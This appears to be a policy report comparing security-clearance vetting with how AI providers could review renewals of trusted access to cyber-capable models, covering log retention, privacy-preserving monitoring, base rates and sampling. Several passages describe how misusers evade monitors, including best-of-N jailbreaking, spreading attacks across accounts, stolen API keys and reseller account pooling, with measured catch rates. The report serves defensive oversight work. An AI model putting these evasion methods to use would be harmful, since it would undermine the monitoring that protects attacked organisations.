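Under the old system, the government reinvestigated people with Secret clearances every ten years and those with Top Secret clearances every five, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Personnel Now Receiving Continuous Security Vetting*. The holder filled in a long questionnaire about matters such as debts, arrests, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators checked police and credit records, and for Top Secret they also interviewed the holder and people who knew them. An official called an adjudicator then decided whether the holder should remain eligible, but little of this process concerned which files the holder had opened.

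The system depended on having enough investigators. After hackers stole millions of background-investigation records in 2015, the agency that conducted most investigations lost much of its capacity. By 2018 it had about 725,000 open cases, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). Officials responded partly by reviewing people less often. Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* cites a 2017 government guide that put the interval between Top Secret reinvestigations at six years because of the backlog.

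Under the old system, clearance holders did not normally lose access because a review was late. In December 2016 the Defense Department reminded its security officers that clearances do not expire, and that an overdue investigation was not in itself a reason to deny access. When investigators fell behind, new applicants waited without access while existing holders kept theirs without a new review.

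### Why the government changed the system

In 2018 the council began Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of how the government vets its staff and contractors. It replaced scheduled reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which is mainly automated record checks. The council's 2025 report gives two main reasons for the change. Under the old schedule, an agency might not learn about a problem until years after it began, and each reinvestigation could be expensive and burdensome.

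Continuous vetting also helped reduce the queue for reinvestigations. By October 2021, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most federal background investigations, had deferred about 145,000 contractor reinvestigations by moving those people into continuous vetting, according to DCSA (2021).

Jones explains that a 1995 presidential order still requires periodic reinvestigation, but officials decided in 2020 that enrolling someone in a suitable continuous vetting programme counts as compliance. An AI provider could quietly weaken an end date in the same way, by deciding that its ordinary monitoring counts as a renewal review.

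### From an alert to a decision

The automated checks search criminal, terrorism and financial databases as well as public records. DCSA (2022) also lists suspicious financial activity and foreign travel. When a check produces an alert, DCSA staff assess whether it is valid and worth pursuing. If it is, investigators gather the facts, and adjudicators decide whether to suspend, revoke or uphold the person's eligibility.

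Continuous vetting can flag a problem quickly. On 31 July 2021, DCSA received an alert about an arrest warrant for attempted murder, issued over an incident the day before, according to the Department of War. The alert led to an arrest. The person's next reinvestigation was five and a half years away, DCSA's director said in Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*.

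DCSA finished enrolling the Defense Department's 3.6 million clearance holders that year, and the rest of the national security workforce followed by the end of 2022. The checks produce about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 enrolled people each quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for late 2025. At that rate, the 40-person testing firm could expect about two alerts a year.

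An actionable alert is only new information that someone needs to review. The council's supplemental metrics separate alerts that were new to officials from those already reported, but do not include the number of people who lost their clearances as a result. About 98 per cent of all clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee on security rules for government contractors.

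Before the government can deny or revoke a contractor's clearance, an independent legal office reviews its written reasons. Over the previous year, that office had examined 1,024 such statements and rejected 90 of them, about 9 per cent, as factually or legally inaccurate. An AI provider could add a similar check before it refuses a renewal, leaving fewer mistakes to correct on appeal.

### How much earlier problems surface

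DCSA estimates that continuous vetting identifies problems an average of three years earlier for high-risk positions, which include those requiring Top Secret clearances, and seven years earlier for moderate-risk positions, which include those requiring Secret clearances.

The agency's 2021 presentation gives similar figures and shows how they were calculated. The agency measured the time between an alert and the date the person's next reinvestigation was due to begin. The average was two years and seven months for Top Secret clearances and seven years and one month for Secret.

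This method assumes that the reinvestigation would have started on time and found the problem, and that nobody would have reported it sooner. The backlog makes the first assumption doubtful, so the real gain may have been larger in some cases. But a colleague or police officer might have reported the most serious problems within days.

The result also depends heavily on how often reviews used to happen. If problems arise evenly over a five-year cycle, an immediate alert comes on average two and a half years before the next review, however serious the problem is. For an access grant with a one-year term, the average gain is only six months. Continuous checks therefore add less when the term is short, although six months is still a long time to let a dangerous user keep access.

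### The position in 2026

Faster alerts help only if someone can act on them. Alerts requiring review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in mid-2025, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Jones estimates from an official chart that new actionable alerts had fallen to about 53,000 a quarter by early 2026. Even so, the number of alert cases awaiting investigation tripled in the following quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000.

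People can keep working in trusted positions while an alert is unresolved, but may be unable to move to a new contract. Contractors complained at a meeting in September 2026 that DCSA gives no reliable timetable for resolving these cases, ClearanceJobs reported. If DCSA suspends a clearance, the holder may have no formal appeal, because appeal rights apply to denials and revocations, not suspensions, according to *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee*, a guide for employers. An AI provider that relied on continuous monitoring would need its own deadline for resolving alerts, or an honest tester could spend months under suspicion without a decision.

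The government has also struggled to build the computer system that should eventually run continuous vetting. The Defense Department expected to finish it in 2019 and now aims for the end of fiscal year 2027. By 2024 the department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones meant to be replaced, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. For now, continuous vetting runs on older systems, and a third of agencies in a GAO survey said the delays had disrupted their use of it. The wider reform has slipped from 2026 to 2028.

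Official statistics on security clearances may be unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 305 statistics from seven agencies and found that 63 per cent were inaccurate or incomplete. A GAO summary of the same audit puts the figure for continuous vetting at 86 per cent. The agencies had sent these statistics to the office that oversees clearances, which used them without a proper process for testing their reliability.

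At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. Agencies had requested 7,716 of them in the first three months of 2025 and only 73 in the quarter that ended in June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for that quarter. By then, 78 per cent of the people the government vets, including those in jobs that require no clearance, were in continuous vetting. The council still rated its progress on managing risk "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

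Some fixed dates remain. Contractors' cleared staff must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years, under a policy DCSA (2026) announced in May. This is sensible, since a person may have a new foreign partner or business interest that appears in no database. A full reinvestigation is now mainly a response to a serious problem. The Energy Department, for example, conducts one only if it cannot resolve an alert or something a person has reported about themselves.

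### Ames and Hanssen

The old reviews failed to catch Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985. The FBI did not arrest him until February 1994. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, the second as part of a routine reinvestigation. The Soviet authorities executed at least ten of the agents he exposed.

The clearest evidence against Ames concerned his personal life. In 1989, on a government salary, he paid $540,000 in cash for a house. A colleague reported his unexplained wealth that year, but the CIA was slow to investigate. In 1992 investigators found that he had made large bank deposits soon after meetings with a Soviet diplomat. Automated financial checks might have flagged the deposits years earlier.

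The way Ames did his job was also evidence. He had permission to meet the diplomat, supposedly to assess him as a possible source, but he stopped filing the required reports on their meetings, and his superiors did not insist on them. Unless someone asked for the paperwork, the meetings looked as legitimate as an exploit that a tester has built for a client.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. To check whether the bureau suspected him, he searched its computerised case files for his own name, his address and terms such as "dead drop", a hidden place where spies leave packages for each other. The system logged these searches, but the FBI did not routinely examine the logs. A reviewer who knew nothing about Hanssen's finances or family could have seen that the searches needed an explanation.

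### Alexis and Teixeira

Aaron Alexis, a computer technician for a contractor, had held a Secret clearance since 2008, when he was in the Navy Reserve. On 16 September 2013, he used a valid pass to enter the Washington Navy Yard, where he killed 12 people. His next reinvestigation was still years away under the ten-year schedule.

Several warning signs had appeared since the Navy cleared Alexis. In 2010, police in Texas arrested him for firing a gun through the ceiling of his flat. In August 2013, he told police in Rhode Island that people were following him and using a microwave machine to send vibrations into his body. The police alerted the local naval base. His employer withdrew his access, then restored it within days without reporting the episode to the government.

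All of this evidence was about Alexis himself. Even a perfect log of the classified files he opened would probably not have warned anyone of the shooting. Continuous vetting might have picked up the Texas arrest, but the Rhode Island police did not arrest him, so officials would have needed someone to pass on the report. A model provider's usage records would have the same limitation as the file log. If a tester used the model only for authorised work and attacked a client with other tools, the records would not show the attack.

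Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard and had a Top Secret clearance. In 2022 he began sharing classified information with people he knew on Discord, an online chat service. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

His school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about guns and Molotov cocktails, but the most useful evidence was how he used classified information. In September 2022, colleagues saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and a supervisor told him to stop. The next month, superiors ordered him to stop looking deeply into intelligence he did not need for his job. In January 2023, a colleague again saw him reading material unrelated to his duties. An Air Force investigation found that some of his superiors knew about several of these incidents but did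 not fully report them, in some cases because they feared that security officials would overreact.

Classified computer systems also recorded what he did. Prosecutors said he used one in July 2022 to search for information about mass shootings, which was unrelated to his job maintaining computers.

DCSA had finished enrolling the Defense Department's clearance holders in continuous vetting before Teixeira began leaking, so the program should have covered him. But its automated checks look for things like arrests and debts, and copying secret reports for online friends doesn't create records of that kind. His clearance did not entitle him to read reports he had no need to know, but his superiors did not enforce that limit.

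### Reviewing a person and reviewing use

These cases are easier to judge in hindsight, since many people with debts or strange search histories never betray anyone. Four notorious failures cannot show how often either type of review would work, but they help distinguish what each type can find.

A review of the person can give a warning before any misuse happens, and it can find danger outside the system, as with Alexis. But reviewers have to infer from someone's circumstances what they might do with their access. A review of use examines what they did with it. It could have caught Hanssen or Teixeira, though only after they had started misusing their access.

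A trustworthy person can also break the rules by mistake. FBI employees need Top Secret clearances, but that did not prevent improper searches of Section 702 data. Another check of debts and foreign contacts would not have helped staff who had misunderstood the rules.

Current AI programmes already divide the work to some extent. Anthropic requires organisations with Red Team Access to run background checks on their users, so the testing firm examines its own staff. The provider can examine how those staff use the model, which the firm's personnel department cannot easily do. If the provider repeated only the identity and background checks at renewal, its system would be much like the old clearance system and would also miss how people used their access.

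Logs alone may not be enough to judge how someone used a model. Teixeira's colleagues recognised that something was wrong because they knew what his job required. A provider can see that a tester has built an exploit for a hospital's payroll software, but it may not know that the tester's firm had assigned them to a bank. The firm's managers do know, so the provider should ask them to match a sample of each tester's work to the jobs they assigned.

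## What usage records contain and who can read them

Comparing a tester's work with the jobs the firm assigned requires a record of that work. The provider can compile one from the traffic, but it deletes much of that traffic within a month, and some customers can arrange for the provider's staff never to see it.

### Kinds of record

The fullest usage records contain the prompts a user sends, the model's answers and any uploaded files. OpenAI may keep prompts and answers in its "abuse monitoring logs", along with information derived from them, such as classifier results.

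Tool calls show what the model tried to do in other software, and how much they reveal depends on where the tool runs. If a model runs code on Anthropic's machines, Anthropic may keep the data from that session for up to 30 days, according to its *API and data retention*. But Anthropic's bash tool, which lets a model issue commands to a computer, runs on the customer's system. Anthropic receives the model's command and whatever result the customer's software sends back, but it cannot see anything else on that computer.

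Account and network data include the workspace, the credential, the time of each request and the internet address it came from. They can also show when the grant was in use. For example, an OpenAI customer can specify in an API request whether it wants Daybreak's reduced refusals, so OpenAI could separate that work from the customer's ordinary coding.

Finally, classifiers produce flags and scores. These are automated estimates about the content, and a reviewer who has only the flag can't check whether it is correct.

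### One day of penetration testing

Suppose a bank hires the 40-person firm to attack its customer website, and one tester spends a day on the job.

| Time | What the tester does | What the provider could record |
|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | Signs in and uploads a scan of the website | Account, time, internet address and the file |
| 10:30 | Asks the model which weaknesses look most serious | The prompt and the answer |
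| 11:45 | Has the model write an exploit for one of them | The code, any tool calls and probably a flag |
| 14:00 | Runs the exploit from a separate laptop | Nothing, unless the tester sends the result to the model |
| 16:30 | Asks the model to draft the report | The findings, and the bank's name if the tester includes it |

The provider would know a good deal about this day, but not whether the bank had agreed to the test. Even if the tester pasted the bank's permission into a prompt, the provider could not be sure it was real, because a criminal could just as easily paste in a forgery. Anthropic's lists of evidence for in-house and government red teams include confirmation that each test is authorised, but its list for testing firms does not, even though these firms attack other people's systems.

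The records also stop at 14:00. The tester still has the exploit on the laptop and could use it the following month against a different bank that runs the same software. The provider would not see that, or any work the tester did with another company's model or a downloaded one.

The name on an account is weak evidence of who was typing. A colleague may have used an unlocked computer, or a thief may have copied a credential. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the attempted misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers.

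The firm could fill some of these gaps by putting a job number in every session. A reviewer could then ask for the contract with that number and check whether it covered the website in the scan. A dishonest tester could enter a real job number while attacking the wrong target, but a reviewer could still find the mismatch. The job number would not help with the exploit on the laptop.

### How long the records last

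Both companies normally delete the content of API requests within 30 days, with exceptions for material that looks dangerous. The periods for Anthropic come from its technical documentation and from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

| Record | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| API prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Flagged content | Up to 2 years | Longer than 30 days if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
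| Classifier results | Scores for flagged chats, up to 7 years | Up to 30 days, with the same exception |
| Files stored through the API | Until deleted or expired | Until deleted or expired |

At the end of a one-year term, a reviewer at Anthropic might have a year of flagged conversations but only a month of ordinary ones. This could make a busy tester look worse than they are. Twelve flags among 6,000 requests might be normal for someone who writes exploits all day, but the reviewer could no longer read the requests that would put those flags in context. Anthropic can also keep a classifier's score for five years after the conversation is deleted, and during that time neither side could use Anthropic's copy of the conversation to show that the classifier was wrong.

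Some records last much longer. When a Claude Code session runs on a user's own machine, Anthropic stores the transcript for six years by default if it is available through the Compliance API, a service for retrieving an organisation's records. The customer can change this period. If the testing firm's transcripts are stored this way, its managers could give a renewal reviewer the transcript of a session from ten months earlier.

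### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers once it has processed them. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this because they have promised their own clients confidentiality. Despite the name, Anthropic may still keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and it retains the results of its safety classifiers. At both companies, the arrangement does not cover some features, such as stored files.

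Anthropic's cyber programme requires retention by default. According to Anthropic's earlier October text, this is meant to help the company monitor for harmful use and detect bad actors. A customer that already has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use the programme without retention, but only for internal work. The testing firm's jobs for clients count as external use, so an exemption would apparently not cover most of its work.

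The programme requires by default that people be able to review automated safety flags. Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's cloud customers use AI models, doesn't yet support this, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations it has exempted from retention. Other customers can't join through Bedrock, even if they are willing to let Anthropic examine their work.

Approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention, which OpenAI decides on separately. A customer that has both must also set up a system called Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber in a project without retention.

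OpenAI can also replace zero data retention with one of two alternatives for a particular customer and model after giving written notice. Under Private Retention, it stores the content in encrypted logs that no person may read unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and let people read it. OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for when it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. This power is sensible when a customer comes under suspicion, though a dishonest customer can take the notice as a warning to stop.

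### Who may read them

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. For customers who gave up zero data retention to use these models, *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that no employee can read their conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

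These are good protections, but they suit an investigation better than a renewal review. A reviewer who wanted to read 20 ordinary sessions at random would have no flag to justify opening them. If Anthropic adopted renewal reviews, it would probably have to tell customers that it might also read their work when a term ended.

Anthropic justifies storing conversations by arguing that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. A classifier that examined each version and then discarded it could miss the attack. This argument supports keeping records for some time, but not for 30 days in particular. An attacker who spread the requests over three months might still escape notice.

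### Records that stay with the customer

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented Private Safety Processing, previewed in August 2026, as a way to look for such patterns without retaining customers' data, while Anthropic required 30 days of logs. Anthropic has since developed its own alternative, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Both systems can leave the records in storage the customer controls and have software search them for misuse, but they differ in who learns the result.

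OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the company receives an alert's category and severity but not the content that triggered it. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the content, for instance in an appeal.

The stored record is also incomplete. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's technical guide, explains that the system saves an exchange only if a classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it. The system encrypts these exchanges and keeps them in the customer's storage for 30 days, while OpenAI holds an index of their locations.

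Suppose the system produces four severe alerts at the testing firm over a year. At renewal, OpenAI's reviewer would know the number and severity of the alerts and the type of activity each involved. The firm might be able to show that all four came from the bank's authorised test, but only if it had saved the exchanges before they expired. OpenAI could reasonably tell customers to preserve the content of every alert until the next renewal. It could also refuse to renew a grant if the customer would not explain a severe alert.

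In Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system, software analyses a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any flags directly to the customer. Customers can store the data in their own cloud account, hold the encryption keys, and have the review fully automated, with no Anthropic employee involved. Anthropic now lists the system among its arrangements for API data, although its cyber programme is still waiting for general availability.

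Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to supply the investigators. A large bank already has a team for this, but at the testing firm, the person reading the flags might sit next to the tester who caused them.

This arrangement should work well against a rogue employee or a thief, since the firm wants to catch both. It protects much less if the firm's owners are the problem, because they would receive the warnings about themselves. Customers who hold their own keys can also remove Anthropic's access to the encrypted data, according to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*. To use such records at renewal, a provider would need a contract requiring the customer to keep them and let the provider read an agreed sample.

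In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open challenges. Appeals are especially difficult at renewal, because the customer would be asking OpenAI to overturn a judgement about content that OpenAI has never seen.

### Summaries of many conversations

A provider could instead give the reviewer a summary of the whole year. Anthropic introduced an early system of this kind, Clio, in December 2024. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, for example of the task the user wanted done. Clio then groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and summary that leave out private details. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a further automated check looks for remaining private information.

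Clio can find patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to discover a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although none of their conversations broke the rules on its own. In a test on invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

Such a summary would be quite good evidence of whether a firm seeking renewal still needs access. If 60 per cent of the firm's sessions concerned exploit development, the firm plainly still used what it had applied for. But the summary would not reveal one tester's single attack on a stranger, because Clio protects customers' privacy by merging individual conversations into larger groups and discarding groups too small to report.

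*Urania* (2025), by Google researchers, describes a system similar to Clio that gives this protection a mathematical guarantee, using differential privacy. The system adds enough randomness that including or removing any one conversation barely changes the summary. In the simplest version of differential privacy, adding a conversation can raise the chance of any given result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.72 and the designer chooses ε. A smaller ε means more privacy.

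The same formula limits what a reviewer can learn about a single act of misuse. Suppose ε is 1 and a reviewer applies a test to the summary that flags a firm with no misuse 5 per cent of the time. Adding one harmful conversation to the firm's records can raise that chance to at most 13.6 per cent, whatever test the reviewer uses. A provider can safely publish such a summary but can't rely on it to rule out misuse by a particular customer.

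### Yearly renewal of access to genetic data

If a provider can't read the records, it must rely more on what the customer reports. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has long done this with genetic data. Its database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) holds genetic and health information about research participants. Scientists need permission to see individual records, because someone might work out whose they are.

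A scientist and their university apply together, describing the planned research. An NIH committee checks that the research fits what the participants agreed to, since some participants allowed only studies of a particular disease. Approval lasts one year. To renew it, the scientist reports on progress, publications and any breaches of the data rules. A scientist who has finished must close the project and destroy the data.

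This is closer to the proposed scheme than anything in export licensing because it has a named holder, a stated purpose, a one-year term and a report on use. But approved scientists can download the data to their university's computers, and NIH then has no log of what they do with it. A report of no breaches may therefore mean either that none occurred or that nobody at the university checked.

The inspector general of NIH's parent department examined these controls in an audit published in February 2019. The auditors accepted that NIH had controls over access to its sensitive data but thought they should be stronger. They recommended that NIH assess the national security risks, update its security policies as new threats emerge, and require those who receive the data to have security training and security plans. A renewal form collects only the evidence it asks for, and NIH had not required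 the training or the plans in more than a decade of yearly renewals.

An AI provider that can read its usage records could check a customer's report against them. If the testing firm reported 60 client tests but had targeted 61 organisations in its sessions, the reviewer could ask first about the unreported one. NIH cannot make that comparison for downloaded data, and neither could a provider whose staff had agreed never to read the sessions.

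## What a renewal review can detect

A renewal review will sometimes flag an honest customer and miss a dishonest one, even if the provider can read every session. The reliability of a flag depends on the review's accuracy and on how common misuse is among the customers reviewed. If misuse is rare, most flagged customers can be honest even when the review is fairly accurate.

### Why most flags can be wrong

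A review's detection rate is the share of holders who misuse their access that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest holders that it flags. A reviewer looking at a flagged account needs to know what share of flags are correct. The provider can calculate this from those two rates and the base rate, which is the share of all holders who misuse their access.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 holders and 100 of them misuse their access. Its review flags 80 per cent of the misusers (80 holders) and 5 per cent of the others (495 holders), so about 14 per cent of the 575 flags are correct. If the provider renewed none of the flagged grants, it would cut off about six honest holders for each misuser, and the other 20 misusers would still get their renewals.

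If p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). This share can change greatly with the base rate, even when d and f stay the same.

| Holders who misuse access | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 10,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 of 10,000 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
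| 10 of 10,000 | 8 | About 500 | 1.6% |

The better a provider vets applicants to a trusted access programme, the fewer misusers it admits, so a later flag is less likely to indicate misuse. A flag on the 40-person testing firm, which has certified staff and background checks, should cause less concern than the same flag on an account opened yesterday with a throwaway email address.

Providers do not appear to have published how often vetted customers misuse their models. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only bans with enough detail for a thorough study. Misuse among all users would in any case be a poor guide to misuse among vetted firms.

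A provider can estimate its detection rate by testing its own reviewers. It could ask trusted security professionals to stage misuse under 20 real grants, without telling the reviewers which ones. If the reviewers caught 16, the estimate would be 80 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be between 56 and 94 per cent. Staged misuse may also be easier to spot than real misuse, because the people staging it have less to lose if they are caught.

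### A second, costlier check

The provider can examine the flagged holders more carefully before it refuses anyone. Suppose it asks all 575 for the written permissions behind several of their jobs and spends ten hours on each holder. If this check confirms 90 per cent of the misusers and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the honest holders, 72 misusers and about 50 honest holders remain flagged, so about 59 per cent of the flags are now correct.

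The second check takes 5,750 hours, compared with 100,000 if the provider did it for all 10,000 holders. It also lets eight more misusers through, so the two checks together catch 72 per cent of all misusers. Four in ten refusals would still go to honest holders, which is too many for a provider to refuse renewal without hearing the holder's side.

These figures assume that the second check does not repeat the mistakes of the first. Suppose software flags a tester for building an exploit against a hospital's payroll system. A human reviewer who reads the same exploit may well be alarmed for the same reason, so their agreement adds little evidence of misuse. The hospital's contract with the tester's firm would be new evidence. The second check is therefore most useful when it draws on information that was not available to the first.

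### False alarms in banking

Banks have dealt with this problem for decades. US law requires them to watch for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity to the government. Software typically flags a customer's transactions when they fit a worrying pattern, staff investigate, and the bank files a report if the activity still looks suspicious.

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 financial institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In one year they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the institutions that tracked inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to one. If both rates held at a single bank, roughly one alert in 600 would lead to an inquiry.

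The institute's members would like lighter rules, and a report that prompts no inquiry may still help an investigator years later. But a low yield is to be expected, because many shopkeepers deposit a lot of cash and few of them are laundering money. Penetration testers have the same problem, since their normal work resembles what the software is meant to detect.

An AI provider reviewing a renewal can show the testing firm the flagged session and ask what it was for. This is an advantage over a US bank, which must not tell customers that it has reported them, so they cannot answer the report.

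### What a sample of sessions can establish

If reading every session is too expensive or too intrusive, a reviewer can read a random sample. Suppose the reviewer reads 300 of a holder's sessions and finds nothing wrong. If 1 per cent of the holder's sessions were harmful, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The reviewer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of the sessions are harmful. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.

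A misuse rate of 1 per cent would still mean 1,000 sessions of misuse out of 100,000. A clean sample rules out routine misuse, but it gives reviewers very little evidence about whether the holder has misused the model a few times.

Suppose that 5 of the 100,000 sessions are harmful. A sample of 300 has a 1.5 per cent chance of including any of them. For a 95 per cent chance, the reviewer would need to read about 45,000 sessions. The reviewer must also recognise a harmful session when they read it. If they recognise only half, finding no harm in 300 sessions supports an upper limit of about 2 per cent on the share of sessions that are harmful, instead of 1 per cent.

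Sampling works better when the unit is larger than a session, such as a target. Suppose the testing firm's sessions show 61 targets, one of them unauthorised. If the reviewer asks for the clients' permissions for five targets, the chance of picking the unauthorised one is about 8 per cent. But 61 permissions are few enough to check in full, which would reveal the missing one, provided the records identify every target.

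The reviewer can also read more of the sessions that seem likely to matter, such as those with safety flags or from accounts that suddenly became busy. Some of the sample should still be random, because otherwise the reviewer will learn only about the kinds of misuse that somebody already thought to look for.

### Automated reading of every session

A model can read all 100,000 sessions, so the provider doesn't have to rely on a sample. The provider then has to decide which of the model's judgements to believe.

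Suppose the model catches four of the five harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The reviewer then receives four correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need about 167 hours to review a single holder. A stricter threshold could reduce the wrong flags to 100, but it would probably miss more of the harmful sessions.

Small error rates also add up over a year. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent per session, an honest holder with 300 sessions has a 95 per cent chance of at least one wrong flag. A rule that denied renewal to anyone with a flag would punish people mainly for using the model a lot. It would be fairer to compare a holder's flags with those of other holders who do similar work and use the model about as much.

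More accurate models will reduce these errors, but they cannot supply missing facts, such as whether a client agreed to a test.

### Misuse across sessions and accounts

Users can also spread misuse across sessions so that each one looks harmless. *Magnet: Detecting Cross-Session AI Misuse Through Capability Accumulation* (August 2026) finds that safeguards which judge each session separately fail in such cases, across several subject areas and model families. It recommends that providers track what the model has helped a user become able to do over time, instead of trying to judge the user's intent.

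This advice works when the user is a member of the public with no reason to assemble an attack. It is less helpful for the testing firm, which was granted access so that it could build up a stock of working exploits. After a year, an honest tester and a criminal might have gained similar abilities, so the reviewer would still have to check whether anyone authorised the work.

The most useful measurements come from *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had AI agents attempt difficult hacking exercises and hid the resulting conversations among harmless ones. A standard monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, caught essentially all the attacks that stayed within a single conversation, but only about 20 per cent of those spread across accounts.

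They then built a monitor that also looks for related activity in other accounts. It groups similar conversations as they arrive, and when a group contains enough weakly suspicious ones, a language model examines them together. The researchers counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
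|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Looking across accounts helped. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor could be set to catch 85 per cent of the attacks while wrongly refusing 4.3 per cent of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to wrongly refuse 9 per cent of them to catch as many attacks.

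But the advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew, and a real provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At a false positive rate of 1.47 per cent, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse 14,700 of them. The tests also treated every hacking exercise as forbidden. A monitor for licensed testers would have to separate authorised exploits from unauthorised ones, which is harder.

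Brown and colleagues also had six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked attack successive versions of it for two months. They used the results to improve it, and found that it also caught many ordinary attempts to trick the model, because people reuse variations of the same trick. They do not claim to have solved the problem, since a determined attacker can still hide some evidence and complete part of a task.

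A renewal review covers one holder, so the reviewer has fewer records to search. This helps if all the misuse took place under that holder's grant. If the misuse involved several holders' accounts, a reviewer who read only that holder's file would see one harmless-looking part of it. The reviewer should therefore also receive any links that the provider's wider monitoring has found between that holder and other customers.

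### Easier and harder things to see

Some problems are visible in counts and account data, while others depend on facts that the provider never receives.

| What the reviewer is looking for | How visible it is | Evidence in the records | What could mislead the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused access | Easier | Few or no requests | The holder spent months waiting for internal approval |
| Use outside the scope | Easier | Kinds of work that the grant does not cover | The grant describes its purposes vaguely |
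| Resale | Easier | Unrelated people's work under one account | The holder is a managed service with many clients |
| Shared accounts | Easier | One login active in several places at once | Staff travel or use software that hides their location |
| Sudden changes in volume | Easier | Request counts over time | The holder won a large contract |
| Rare misuse | Harder | A few sessions among thousands | A sample misses them, or wrong flags bury them |
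| A harmful purpose behind ordinary dual-use work | Harder | Requests like those of honest users | The deciding facts are in contracts or people's heads |
| Harm after the output leaves the system | Harder | Usually nothing | The records look complete |

Resale is easier to detect because it changes the pattern of traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. Even a reviewer who did not understand the science in those messages could see that one researcher had not written them all.

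Resellers try to avoid detection. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that some attackers use services that pool many accounts, which can mask the activity of individual users. Google suggests that providers analyse network data associated with these services. This doesn't require reading prompts, so a provider could do it even for customers whose content it has agreed not to see.

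Request volume is a less reliable sign of stolen access when the account is already busy. A thief's 50 requests a day will stand out on a graph if the account has been idle since March, but they will fall within the normal variation if the testing firm already sends 5,000 a day. Anthropic describes a hacktivist, someone who hacks for political reasons, who used stolen API keys and whose traffic blended in with that of the keys' rightful owners.

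A user's purpose is much harder to detect. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers most commonly use language models as everyone else does, to do research and fix technical problems. Anthropic gives the example of a man at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to buy goods with military uses through other countries. Each of his requests, such as asking for a price quote or looking up a supplier, seemed mundane on its own.

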